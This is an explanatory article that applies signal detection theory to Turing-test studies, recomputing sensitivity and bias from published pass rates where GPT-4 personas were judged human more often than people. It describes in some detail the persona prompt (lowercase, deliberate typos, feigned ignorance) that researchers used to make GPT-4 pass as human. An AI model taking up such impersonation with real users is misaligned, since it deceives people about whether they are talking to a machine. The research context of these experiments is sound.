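# Sensitivity and response bias in human-or-AI judgements: why GPT-4 was judged human more often than humans

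## What are sensitivity and response bias in a human-or-AI judgement?

A human-or-AI judgement is a verdict on whether the other party in a conversation, usually a typed one, is a person or a machine. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 as an "imitation game". A judge questions a witness over a text-only link and tries to work out whether the witness is a person or a machine. Since large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 became able to converse fluently, researchers have run versions of the test on thousands of people. In some versions, the judge only reads the transcript of a finished conversation. In these versions, both people and language models have judged a GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged real people to be human.

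How often judges call GPT-4 or a person human depends on the judges' sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well they can tell people from machines, and response bias is how readily they answer "human", regardless of which they are judging. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions based on noisy evidence, provides a way to estimate the two separately using only the judges' verdicts.

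### One judge, one witness, one verdict

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, used the simplest form of the task. A judge chatted for up to five minutes with one witness, either a person or a program, and then gave one verdict, "human" or "AI". Every witness was supposed to appear human. The pass rate for each type of witness is the percentage of verdicts that were "human". It was 66% for human witnesses, 49.7% for the best GPT-4 witness, which used a persona codenamed Dragon, and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

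The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well judges can tell humans from AI. People were the witnesses in only 793 of the 4,730 games that Jones and Bergen analysed, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right in 83% of them. Scoring judges on human witnesses alone doesn't help, because a judge who always answers "human" then gets full marks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* makes the same point with a memory test in which someone says "yes" to all 25 faces from an earlier list. That person may have a superb memory, or may have no memory of the faces and a habit of saying yes.

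Testing equal numbers of both kinds removes the most obvious form of this problem, but response bias can still lower a person's score. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people taking a memory test that mixes old and new faces. The first correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, for an average of 74% correct. On the signal detection model, their memories are equally good even though their scores differ, because the second person is more willing to say "old".

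In an appendix to their paper, Jones and Bergen note that raw accuracy combines spotting an AI with recognising a person, and they rescore each judge using sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory. The rescoring changed little in their analysis of whether age, education or familiarity with chatbots made for better judges, but it matters much more for explaining why one witness passes more often than another.

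### From an impression to a verdict

Mathematicians and engineers worked out the theory in the early 1950s to decide whether a noisy channel carried a signal or only noise. Psychologists adopted it for experiments on hearing, vision and memory, and David Green and John Swets wrote the standard treatment, their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The labels "signal" and "noise" remain, though the model applies to any task that involves telling two kinds of thing apart.

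In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of trying to tell whether someone is there on a foggy street at night. You might faintly hear footsteps, see an outline or smell perfume, and your brain combines these cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. Similarly, the theory treats a judge in a Turing test as combining jokes, typing errors, odd pauses and answers about the weather into one impression of humanness, on a scale from "plainly a machine" to "plainly a person".

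That impression varies from one conversation to the next, even among witnesses of the same kind. Some people are stiff or evasive in chat (a few of Jones and Bergen's human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun), and a program does better in some conversations than in others. Two readers may also get different impressions from the same transcript. So the impressions left by human witnesses form one bell curve, those left by AI witnesses form another, and the two curves overlap. The standard version of the model gives both curves the same standard deviation and uses it as the unit of the scale.

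The judge must answer either "human" or "AI", so they also need a criterion, which is the amount of apparent humanness a witness must show before they answer "human". The conversation doesn't determine where the criterion should be. According to Landy, it should depend on what the judge expects and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A judge who thinks that almost nobody else is online will want strong evidence before answering "human". For this reason, Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 games in which the judge had met an AI three times in a row, since user feedback suggested that such a run led judges to expect another AI. But a judge who wants to avoid the rudeness of calling a real person a bot will accept weaker evidence, and so will mistake more machines for humans.

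On this account, a judge who wrongly calls a chatbot human does so because their impression of it was above the criterion, not because they guessed. Similarly, an 18-gram weight can sometimes feel heavier than a 20-gram one.

### The measures

With "human" as the yes answer, a verdict of "human" on a person is a hit and the same verdict on an AI is a false alarm. A verdict of "AI" is a miss when the witness was a person and a correct rejection when it was not. Four outcomes, but only two free numbers, because the misses are whatever the hits leave over and the correct rejections are whatever the false alarms leave over:

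H (hit rate) = "human" verdicts on human witnesses ÷ all verdicts on human witnesses

F (false-alarm rate) = "human" verdicts on AI witnesses ÷ all verdicts on AI witnesses

Both are simply pass rates. The next step turns each into a distance. The function z, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, takes a proportion and gives back a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If 84% of human witnesses pass, then the average human witness must stand about one standard deviation above the criterion, because that is where a bell curve has to be centred for 84% of it to clear the bar. So z(H) is the distance from the criterion up to the middle of the human curve, and z(F) is the distance from the criterion up to the middle of the AI curve. Subtract one from the other and the criterion drops out:

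d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the gap between the two curves in standard deviations. The measure of bias uses the same two distances but averages them and reverses the sign:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The bias measure c shows where the criterion lies relative to the point halfway between the curves. A negative c means the criterion is on the machine side of that point, so the judge leans toward answering "human", and a positive c means a lean toward "AI".

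The same formulas come out if one starts from the model instead. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, put zero at the halfway point, so that the two curves have their centres at +d'/2 and −d'/2 and the criterion sits at c. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the function that z inverts. Then

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

and solving for the two unknowns returns the definitions above. There are two observed rates and two quantities to estimate, so some d' and some c will fit any pair of pass rates between 0 and 1 exactly. That is convenient, but it also means that a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

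A d' of zero means that judges cannot tell the two kinds of witness apart. A negative d' means that they judge the AI to be human more often than they do people. Stanislaw and Todorov's standard tutorial, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), attributes negative values to sampling error or to people mixing up the response options, which is reasonable when the task is telling a tone from silence. When the task involves imitations, the fake may also seem more genuine than the real thing. One hypothesis in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), a study in which passengers judged whether a person or an AI was driving, was that the AI driver might give off the stronger signal of humanness.

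Jones and Bergen's pass rates show how c can mislead. Comparing Dragon's 49.7% with the human witnesses' 66% gives a d' of 0.42 and a c of −0.20, a mild lean toward "human". Comparing ELIZA's 22% with the same 66% gives a d' of 1.18 and a c of +0.18, a mild lean toward "AI". (These values are calculated from the published rates; the paper does not give them.) Yet judges could not know in advance which program they would face, and may well have held every witness to the same standard. The halfway point between the human and AI curves moved because ELIZA's curve lies further down the scale than Dragon's. Since c measures the judge's criterion relative to that halfway point, it can change sign when only the witnesses change.

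### Which answer counts as "yes"

Treating "human" as the yes answer is a choice. *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* makes the same one, with the human driver as signal and the AI driver as noise. Jones and Bergen's appendix does the reverse and counts an AI correctly called "AI" as a hit. Reversing the convention changes the hit rate to 1 − F and the false-alarm rate to 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), the difference between the two z values, and so sensitivity, stays the same, but their sum changes sign, and so does c. A c of +0.5 therefore means a lean toward "AI" if "human" is the yes answer and a lean toward "human" if "AI" is. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors also leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses its sign again.

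In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on group tasks by text chat, some of them with undisclosed AI teammates. Participants then labelled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI. With AI as the signal, these are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and they give a d' of 0.117, which Yan and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

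For bias, the paper reports a different index, β, which is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the criterion and equals 1 when there is no bias. The reported value is 1.065, and the paper describes the tendency toward "human" as slight. But the logarithm of β is c multiplied by d', so when d' is close to zero, β will be close to 1 wherever the criterion is. The same two rates give a c of about 0.54 away from "AI" (−0.54 with "human" as the yes answer), which is not slight. Some of this bias comes from the "Not sure" answers, about a sixth of the total, which the calculation counts as failures to say "AI". Counting only explicit verdicts of "human" gives pass rates of 55.8% for people and 52.3% for the AI teammates, and c shrinks to −0.10. Sensitivity is tiny either way, but the size of the bias depends on how the "Not sure" answers are counted.

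In some designs, c measures a preference for whichever answer came first rather than a lean toward "human". For example, in *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges two written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked which was which. When GPT-4 was the judge and had to pick out the AI's answer, its c was −0.715, a strong preference for the first answer.

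### Two judges with the same sensitivity

Suppose two judges read the same transcripts, half with human witnesses and half with AI witnesses. The lax judge judges 80% of the people and 60% of the AIs to be human, while the strict judge does so for 40% of the people and 20% of the AIs.

| | Lax judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
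| d' | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| AIs caught | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy, half the witnesses AI | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy, nine in ten witnesses AI | 44% | 76% |

The two judges are equally good at telling people from machines, and equally accurate. But the strict judge catches twice as many AIs, and also mistakes 60% of the real people for AIs, compared with 20% for the lax judge. The strict judge would therefore seem better than the lax one to anyone who looked only at the AI witnesses, and worse to anyone who looked only at the human witnesses.

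The two judges are equally accurate only because their criteria are the same distance either side of halfway and there are equal numbers of people and AIs. If nine in ten witnesses were AIs, the strict judge would be right 76% of the time and the lax judge 44%, though their sensitivity would be unchanged. Accuracy also depends on the criterion's location. On an even mix, a third judge with the same d' of 0.59 but a very lax criterion (c = −1.5) would judge 96% of the people and 89% of the AIs to be human, and so be right only 54% of the time. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would be right about 62% of the time.

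All of these judges lie on one curve. Plot the false-alarm rate along the horizontal axis and the hit rate up the vertical axis, and the strict judge is a point at (0.20, 0.40), the lax judge a point at (0.60, 0.80). Now hold d' at 0.59 and slide the criterion from very strict to very lax. The point starts in the bottom left corner, where nobody passes, rises through the strict judge, then the unbiased one at roughly (0.38, 0.62), then the lax one, and ends in the top right corner, where everybody passes. This is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, which according to Acoustics Today (2021) Green and Swets defined in the second chapter of their book. Its formula follows from the definition of d':

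H = Φ(z(F) + d')

Sensitivity (d') determines the shape of the ROC curve, and the criterion determines where on that curve a judge falls. When d' is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal, along which people and AIs are judged human equally often. Positive values bow the curve toward the top left corner, and negative values put it below the diagonal. The area under the curve summarises sensitivity without depending on any one criterion. For these judges the area is 0.66, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person seems more human than a randomly chosen AI.

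Finding the curve for real judges requires more than one pair of rates. Experimenters can get more pairs by shifting the judges' criterion, for example by telling them that human witnesses will be rare or by penalising one kind of mistake more heavily. They can also ask for graded answers, from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", and treat each step on the scale as a separate criterion.

Graded answers also let researchers check whether the human and AI curves are equally wide. With both axes in z units, the ROC points fall on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two widths, so a slope of 1 means the widths are equal. Yes-or-no verdicts don't allow this check, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths particularly suspect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that measured ROC curves often depart from it. There is no strong reason to expect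 equal widths here, since the human witnesses are many different people and the AI witness may be a single model with a single prompt. If the widths differ, d' is affected by response bias, so the same judges looking at the same witnesses would produce a different d' if they changed only their criterion.

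## Which experiments found GPT-4 judged human more often than humans?

Most of the evidence that GPT-4 can be judged human more often than people are comes from tests by one research group at the University of California, San Diego, using versions of a single persona prompt. The group has run the test in three formats. In the interactive test, the judge questions the witness. In the displaced test, a person who took no part in the conversation judges the transcript. In the inverted test, a language model judges the transcript. People were judged human more often than GPT-4 in the first two interactive tests, but GPT-4 came out ahead with judges who only read the transcripts.

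### The interactive tests

The first displaced and inverted tests reused conversations from Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, in which human witnesses passed 66% of the time and Dragon, the best GPT-4 witness, passed 49.7% of the time. The human witnesses were unpaid visitors who came to a public website through social media. The site paired each player with either another player or a program, and when it paired two people it randomly assigned the roles of judge and witness. The instructions asked witnesses to convince the judge that they were human, but some pretended to be an AI, and Jones and Bergen warn that their results may underestimate human performance as a result. However, some judges saw through the act and gave it as their reason for answering "human", so it's hard to say how much it lowered the human pass rate overall.

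The 49.7% pass rate was the highest in a wide range. Jones and Bergen built 45 AI witnesses by combining GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 with different prompts and temperatures (the temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is). With the worst prompt, GPT-4 passed 6% of the time. The pass rate with Dragon's prompt was only 30% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7.

Picking the best of 45 witnesses tends to overstate its pass rate, because part of its lead is usually luck. This is a small concern here because the site's software sent more players to the witnesses that were doing well. Dragon therefore played 855 games, enough to estimate its pass rate to within about three percentage points either way. It also continued to do well when the researchers tested it on new people.

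Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran that second test under stricter conditions. They registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 500 people through Prolific, a paid-study site, and randomly assigned each person either to be a witness or to question one kind of witness. Everybody played once. GPT-4, using a lightly edited Dragon prompt, was judged human 54% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people. With only about a hundred games for each kind of witness, the estimate for GPT-4 is imprecise (95% interval 44% to 63%), but the gap between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant.

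People weren't judged human more often than AI in every interactive test, though. The published version of the study, which kept the same title (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication with undergraduates. In it, the newer GPT-4o with the same prompt was judged human 77% of the time, and people 71%. The six-point gap is weak evidence that GPT-4o did better. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), which reused the students' conversations, reports 616 games, 221 with human witnesses and 395 split among ten AI witnesses. Even if GPT-4o with this prompt had played all 395, the gap would not be statistically significant on a standard test of two proportions.

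### The persona prompt

Jones and Bergen used a prompt that later papers call TIKTOK. They told the model that it had heard about the game on TikTok and joined out of curiosity. Its persona was young, blunt and "kind of sassy". It was to type mostly in lowercase with little punctuation, misspell words through haste, and never write a full sentence where a word or two would do. It could use "bet" and "fr" very occasionally, but never dated slang such as "innit". It was also to be bad at maths, know little about most things and admit it, and speak only the languages on a list. The limit on languages is useful because switching languages was among the judges' most effective strategies in 2023.

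The rest of the prompt gave the model the rules that human players saw, a name, a city, the local time and some news from after its training data ended. If a judge asked about the weather, the model was to make an educated guess. The software delayed each message according to its length, so that the model wouldn't reply at superhuman speed.

The human witnesses were told to convince the judge that they were human, while GPT-4 was given a persona that was "not even really going to try". Its prompt also included the official goal, but in the voice of somebody who found it funny to have to defend being human. The researchers had developed the prompt by reading transcripts and verdicts and then revising it, whereas the human witnesses got no such coaching. The pass rate therefore compares GPT-4 using a well-tested prompt with people who were improvising, some of them half-heartedly.

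### Students reading the transcripts

GPT-4's lead first appeared in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024). The researchers drew 500 transcripts from the 2023 experiment, half with human witnesses and half with AIs. Dragon had the same share of the sample as of the full experiment, and the researchers chose its transcripts so that the original judges had split about evenly on them, with 50.9% answering "human". The published percentages imply that the sample included 55 Dragon transcripts.

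The new judges were 109 undergraduates working for course credit. Each read 50 transcripts, so about ten students judged each transcript. They knew that some witnesses were people and some were AIs, but the instructions didn't give the proportions. For each transcript, they gave a verdict, a confidence level and a reason.

The students answered "human" for 58.2% of the human witnesses and 78% of Dragon's transcripts. They read the same conversations as the original judges, but Dragon's pass rate was 27 points higher than it had been with those judges. The human witnesses' pass rate was a little lower than the 66% in the full 2023 experiment. Overall, the students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges.

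Dragon's 78% is also not inflated by selecting the best performer, because the researchers chose Dragon based on its results with interactive judges, before any student had read a transcript.

The experiments include ELIZA to check whether the students were clicking "human" without much thought or seeing a person behind any text. ELIZA matches patterns in the user's message and returns a stock reply or a rearrangement of the user's own words, yet its users in the 1960s were quick to credit it with understanding. If the students had judged ELIZA human as often as they judged people human, their verdicts on GPT-4 would mean little. They recognised ELIZA as an AI 85% of the time, so they were paying attention and were willing to answer "AI".

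Rejecting ELIZA doesn't show how demanding the judges were, because its replies often don't fit the conversation and even a judge with a very low bar for humanness could reject it. ELIZA is also an imperfect baseline. In 2023 it passed more often than every GPT-3.5 witness, partly because some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

The transcripts did contain some information about which witnesses were human and which were AI. Rathi and colleagues used a small language model to measure how much less probable the witnesses' messages became when they altered a few words. AI messages tended to lose more probability than human ones. A cut-off on this measure classified 69% of the witnesses correctly, more than any of the judges did, but the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 500 transcripts, which gave it an advantage over the judges.

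The drop in accuracy from 64.8% to 48.6% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The interactive judges came from social media and the readers were university students, so the two groups may have differed in how much they knew about chatbots or how much they cared. The students also did worse on longer transcripts, although more text might be expected to provide more evidence. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the original judges ended a conversation early once something revealed whether the witness was human or AI, which would leave the best clues in the short transcripts.

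### GPT-4 as the judge

Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 500 transcripts, one at a time, with almost the same instructions. GPT-4 judged 34.8% of the people and 70.9% of the Dragon witnesses to be human, a gap of 36 points and the widest in any of the group's tests. Overall, GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, though neither ever judged ELIZA to be human. The two models agreed with each other on 69% of transcripts and with the original human judges on 44%.

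The students had an advantage over the models because they read 50 transcripts in a row and could compare them. To give GPT-4 the same advantage, the researchers showed it a series of 50 and kept its earlier verdicts and reasons in view, without telling it which verdicts were correct. Its accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58%. The students' accuracy was 48.6%, so on these figures GPT-4 did better than the students once it could see a series. With only 50 transcripts, its lead over the students could easily be due to chance, but its improvement is probably real. The paper says GPT-4 matched the students' accuracy, which it gives as 58.2%, and Rathi (2025) repeats the comparison in the slides for a talk on the paper, but 58.2% is the students' pass rate for human witnesses.

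The comparison without the series contains a second error. Rathi and colleagues report no significant difference between GPT-4 and the students (z = 1.75, p = 0.81), but a z of 1.75 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.08. The difference is still not significant at the usual threshold, but the corrected p is much weaker support for the claim that the two were equally good.

### The 2025 replication

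*Judging the Judges* removed the difference in recruitment by drawing the interactive judges and the readers from the same undergraduate population. Rathi, Bergen and Jones ran half of one group's study, half of the other's, and then the remaining halves. Fifty readers judged 50 transcripts each, for 2,500 verdicts. The AI witnesses were ELIZA and GPT-4o under nine prompts.

This time, readers were right 60% of the time and interactive judges 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers also agreed with the original verdict on 68% of transcripts, up from 55% in the earlier study. Much of the 16-point drop in that study may therefore have occurred because of who the readers were, rather than because they couldn't ask questions.

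Readers again answered "human" more often for the TIKTOK persona's transcripts (84%) than for the human ones (73%, p = 0.001). The researchers hadn't preregistered this comparison, but that matters less because the first group of students had shown the same pattern. Readers correctly identified ELIZA as an AI 88% of the time.

GPT-4o's pass rate depended heavily on the prompt. It passed 64% of the time with SARDONIC, which had it play someone sarcastic and moody. It passed 30% of the time with MINIMAL, which contained only the usual practical information and instructions that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the judge that it was human. Human witnesses get a similar brief, and their pass rate was 43 points higher. Across all the AI witnesses, readers answered "human" 47% of the time, well below the rate for people. The finding that "GPT-4 is judged more human than humans" therefore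 holds for GPT-4o with one particular persona but not with a plainer prompt.

GPT-4o judged very differently from GPT-4. It answered "human" for 81% of all transcripts, including 92% of those with people and 95% of those with the TIKTOK persona, but it correctly identified ELIZA as an AI 84% of the time. The persona was again judged human more often than people were, but the gap was only three points, which could be due to chance with 221 human transcripts. This is therefore weak evidence of a second case in which a language model judged the AI human more often than it did people.

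The pass rates from the group's tests are below. The persona is Dragon or its close descendants throughout.

| Test | Judges | People | Persona | Persona's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, 2023 | Website visitors | 66% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | −16 |
| Interactive, 2024 | Prolific participants | 67% | 54% (GPT-4) | −13 |
| Interactive, 2025 | Students | 71% | 77% (GPT-4o) | +6 |
| Displaced, 2023 transcripts | Students | 58.2% | 78% (GPT-4) | +20 |
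| Inverted, 2023 transcripts | GPT-4 | 34.8% | 70.9% (GPT-4) | +36 |
| Displaced, 2025 transcripts | Students | 73% | 84% (GPT-4o) | +11 |
| Inverted, 2025 transcripts | GPT-4o | 92% | 95% (GPT-4o) | +3 |

### Newer models as judges and witnesses

GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and as judges they are now far behind newer models. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave language models 557 pairs of transcripts, each with one human and one AI witness, and asked which witness was human. The pairs come from a later San Diego test that included GPT-4.5 as a witness and is described in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%. The people who had held the conversations were right 55% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

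Persona prompts still make it harder for language models and people to identify the human. Without a persona, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%; with one, they fell to 59% and 58%. People fell from 69% to 40%, so they picked the AI as the human in three pairs out of five. The best language models now pick the human more often than an AI with a persona, but only by a small margin. Even that margin may be inflated because, as Hager and colleagues point out, the judge models are newer than the models they judged and may have seen the older models' writing in training. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, was the most accurate judge in the benchmark. It chose correctly 89% of the time, and persona prompts made little difference to it.

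Zhao and colleagues found a similar change between generations with short written answers. When asked to pick the human's answer, GPT-4 tended to pick GPT-4's instead (d' of −1.11). GPT-5 had a d' of about 2 when judging answers by people and by GPT-5. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested more recent judges, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that they can identify an author as a person or an AI from a single text. Speech was harder for the nine models in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which averaged 45% accuracy on spoken dialogues, compared with 73% for people. Several models, including an audio version of GPT-4o, answered "human" for most dialogues.

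The evidence on newer witnesses is more limited, and none of it comes from giving outside readers a text chat with a 2026 model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, people did not judge GPT-5's answers human more often than human ones. They could still tell the two apart, though less well than with GPT-4. In Yan and colleagues' group chats, people still passed slightly more often than the AI teammates. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, judges finished 17 games with the right answer, 16 with the wrong one and 3 undecided. The researchers had expected the language and culture to reveal the model as an AI, but it passed by the criterion they had registered in advance. However, 36 games are too few to show whether it did better than the people. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone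 was both judge and witness, and the participants still sometimes took the models for people.

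## Does accuracy below chance mean judges had humans and AI the wrong way round?

Not necessarily. Researchers use "below chance" for three different results, and only one of them means that judges found an AI more human than people:

- The judges are right about fewer than half of the AI witnesses. This is the same as F > 50%, and the human witnesses don't come into it.
- The judges are right about fewer than half of all the witnesses. If p is the share of witnesses who are people, overall accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), so it depends on both pass rates and on the mix.
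- An AI passes more often than people do, so F > H. Only this result implies a negative d'.

A judge who ignored the transcripts and answered "human" 78% of the time would judge 78% of the people and 78% of the AIs to be human. The judge's d' would be zero, but they would be right about only 22% of the AIs. Their overall accuracy would be 50% on an even mix of people and AIs, and 42% in the 2025 replication, where 64% of the witnesses were AIs. In the replication, the judge would therefore be below chance both on the AIs and overall, without having humans and AI the wrong way round.

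A judge can also have people and AIs the wrong way round and still be right most of the time. Suppose nine in ten witnesses are AIs, and the judge labels 10% of the people and 15% of the AIs as human. Then d' is −0.25, but 78% of the verdicts are correct.

### Accuracy on the AI witnesses alone

Before their 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues predicted that judges would perform at chance when deciding whether GPT-4 was a human or a machine. They tested this by comparing GPT-4's pass rate with 50%. The rate was 54%, which was not significantly different, so they concluded that people were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4.

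A 50% benchmark makes sense if judges who can't tell GPT-4 from a person answer "human" half the time, but these judges answered "human" for 67% of the people. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have judged about 67% of the GPT-4 witnesses human too. The actual figure was 13 points lower, which gives a low but nonzero d' of +0.34. That difference was statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*.

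Jones and Bergen had pointed out a year earlier that a witness who said nothing could reach the 50% benchmark if the judges guessed. They described a stricter test, in which an AI must pass as often as people do. This is the same comparison that d' makes, and they noted that none of their 2023 AI witnesses met the standard.

In the replication, Rathi and colleagues ran both tests on the TIKTOK persona. Students who read the transcripts judged it human 84% of the time, far from 50% (z = −9.12), and Rathi and colleagues describe them as significantly worse than chance at identifying it. Comparing the 84% with the 73% rate for people gave a much smaller test statistic (z = 3.22). Only the second result is evidence of a reversal, because students who answered "human" 84% of the time, whether the witness was a person or an AI, would have produced the first result too.

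The difference matters even more when GPT-4o is the judge. It judged the persona human 95% of the time, so its accuracy on the persona was again significantly below the 50% chance level, but it also judged 92% of the people human. Its failure to identify the persona as AI is therefore mostly part of a general tendency to answer "human".

Newer models have the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) describes pilot work in which four commercial models judged short German chat messages. Students wrote some of the messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the rest. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages "AI" with any of the five prompts tested. About four fifths of the messages in the collection were AI-generated, so overall accuracy can't have been much above a third. All four models were therefore well below chance, both on the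 AI messages and overall.

But the models also rated their confidence, so Laubrock could check how well they ranked the messages from most human to most AI-like. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means no sensitivity. For Claude Opus 4.6, the area was between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, equivalent to a d' of about 0.7 to 1.8. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was between 0.20 and 0.34, or a d' of about −1.2 to −0.6. So although the two models' verdicts on the AI messages looked much the same, the smaller model had the messages in the wrong order, while Claude Opus 4.6 had them mostly in the right order but still judged nearly all of them human.

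### Accuracy over all the witnesses

With equal numbers of people and AIs, the formula for overall accuracy simplifies to

accuracy = 50% + (H − F) ÷ 2

In this case, accuracy below 50% means that the AIs, taken together, were judged human more often than the people were, but this doesn't necessarily hold for other mixes of humans and AIs.

The speech test in *Human or Machine?* used three kinds of dialogue: between two people, between a person and a machine, and a "pseudo-human" kind that also counted as machine-generated. Baichuan-Audio, one of the models used as a judge, classified 36% of them correctly. GPT-4 classified 36.4% of the Turing test transcripts correctly, so the two models seem equally bad.

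Baichuan-Audio and GPT-4 failed in different ways, though. Baichuan-Audio answered "human" for 82% of the dialogues between people and 85% of those between a person and a machine, which gives a d' of only −0.12 (−0.25 on the pseudo-human dialogues). Its accuracy was low because it answered "human" to most dialogues in a test where most of the correct answers were "machine". It correctly labelled more of the human dialogues than the human judges did (they got 70%). GPT-4's transcripts were half human and half AI, so the mix can't explain its 36.4% accuracy. Its d' over all the AI witnesses was about −0.70.

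The average across the nine speech models is similar to Baichuan-Audio's result but less extreme. The models were right 45% of the time overall, but they judged 62% of the dialogues between people to be human and 60% of those between a person and a machine. This gives a d' of about 0.07, which is almost no sensitivity in either direction.

### When an AI passes more often than people

The San Diego papers don't report d' or c for the comparisons between people and the persona, but both follow from the published pass rates. For the students who read the 2023 transcripts, H is 58.2% and F, for Dragon, is 78%. The corresponding z values are 0.207 and 0.772, so

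d' = 0.207 − 0.772 = −0.57

c = −(0.207 + 0.772) ÷ 2 = −0.49

The same arithmetic gives the other rows. As before, a negative c is a lean toward "human".

| Test | Judges | People (H) | Persona (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, 2023 | Website visitors | 66% | 49.7% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| Interactive, 2024 | Prolific participants | 67% | 54% | +0.34 | −0.27 |
| Interactive, 2025 | Students | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | −0.65 |
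| Displaced, 2023 transcripts | Students | 58.2% | 78% | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| Inverted, 2023 transcripts | GPT-4 | 34.8% | 70.9% | −0.94 | −0.08 |
| Displaced, 2025 transcripts | Students | 73% | 84% | −0.38 | −0.80 |
| Inverted, 2025 transcripts | GPT-4o | 92% | 95% | −0.24 | −1.52 |

d' can be converted into the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person would seem more human than a randomly chosen AI witness. If the curves for humans and AI are equally wide, the students' d' of −0.57 for Dragon witnesses gives a probability of 34%. The probability is 25% for GPT-4 and 43% for GPT-4o. In the 2024 interactive test, where d' was positive, it is 60%.

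GPT-4 has the strongest reversal (d' = −0.94) and the weakest bias toward "human", with almost none measured, while GPT-4o has by far the largest bias and only a small reversal. If bias toward "human" put the persona ahead of people, one would expect the opposite pattern, although seven rows from different judges and witnesses are not conclusive.

GPT-4o's d' of −0.24 also looks large for a three-point lead because z stretches differences near the ends of the scale. Going from 92% to 95% adds about a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from 50% to 53% adds less than a tenth. The −0.24 therefore depends on a handful of transcripts, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a smaller version of the students' −0.38.

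### Was it one witness or AI in general?

Each negative value above comes from comparing people with a single persona. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* also reports "below chance accuracy overall" in its abstract, which covers all the AI witnesses. For the students, overall accuracy was 48.6%.

Half of the transcripts had human witnesses, and the students identified 58.2% of those witnesses correctly. Their overall accuracy was 48.6%, so they must have identified about 39% of the AIs correctly and judged the other 61% to be human. Comparing 58.2% with 61% gives a d' of about −0.07. This is nearly zero, so on average the students couldn't tell the AI witnesses from people, but they didn't have them the wrong way round to any meaningful degree.

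The small reversal comes from Dragon, which supplied 55 of the 250 AI transcripts. Without those transcripts, the AI pass rate falls to about 56% and d' rises to about +0.05, so the students were still poor judges of the other AIs. In the original interactive games, the next-best GPT-4 witness passed only 39% of the time, and most of the others did worse.

GPT-4's reversal as a judge was much broader. It correctly identified 34.8% of the people and was right on 36.4% of all transcripts, so it must have judged about 62% of the AIs to be human, which gives a d' of −0.70. Without Dragon, it still judged the AIs human about 60% of the time, for a d' of −0.63. These other AIs include ELIZA, which GPT-4 never judged to be human, so it must have judged the remaining language models human even more often. GPT-4 therefore had people and language models the wrong way round in general, and Dragon was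 only a somewhat stronger case.

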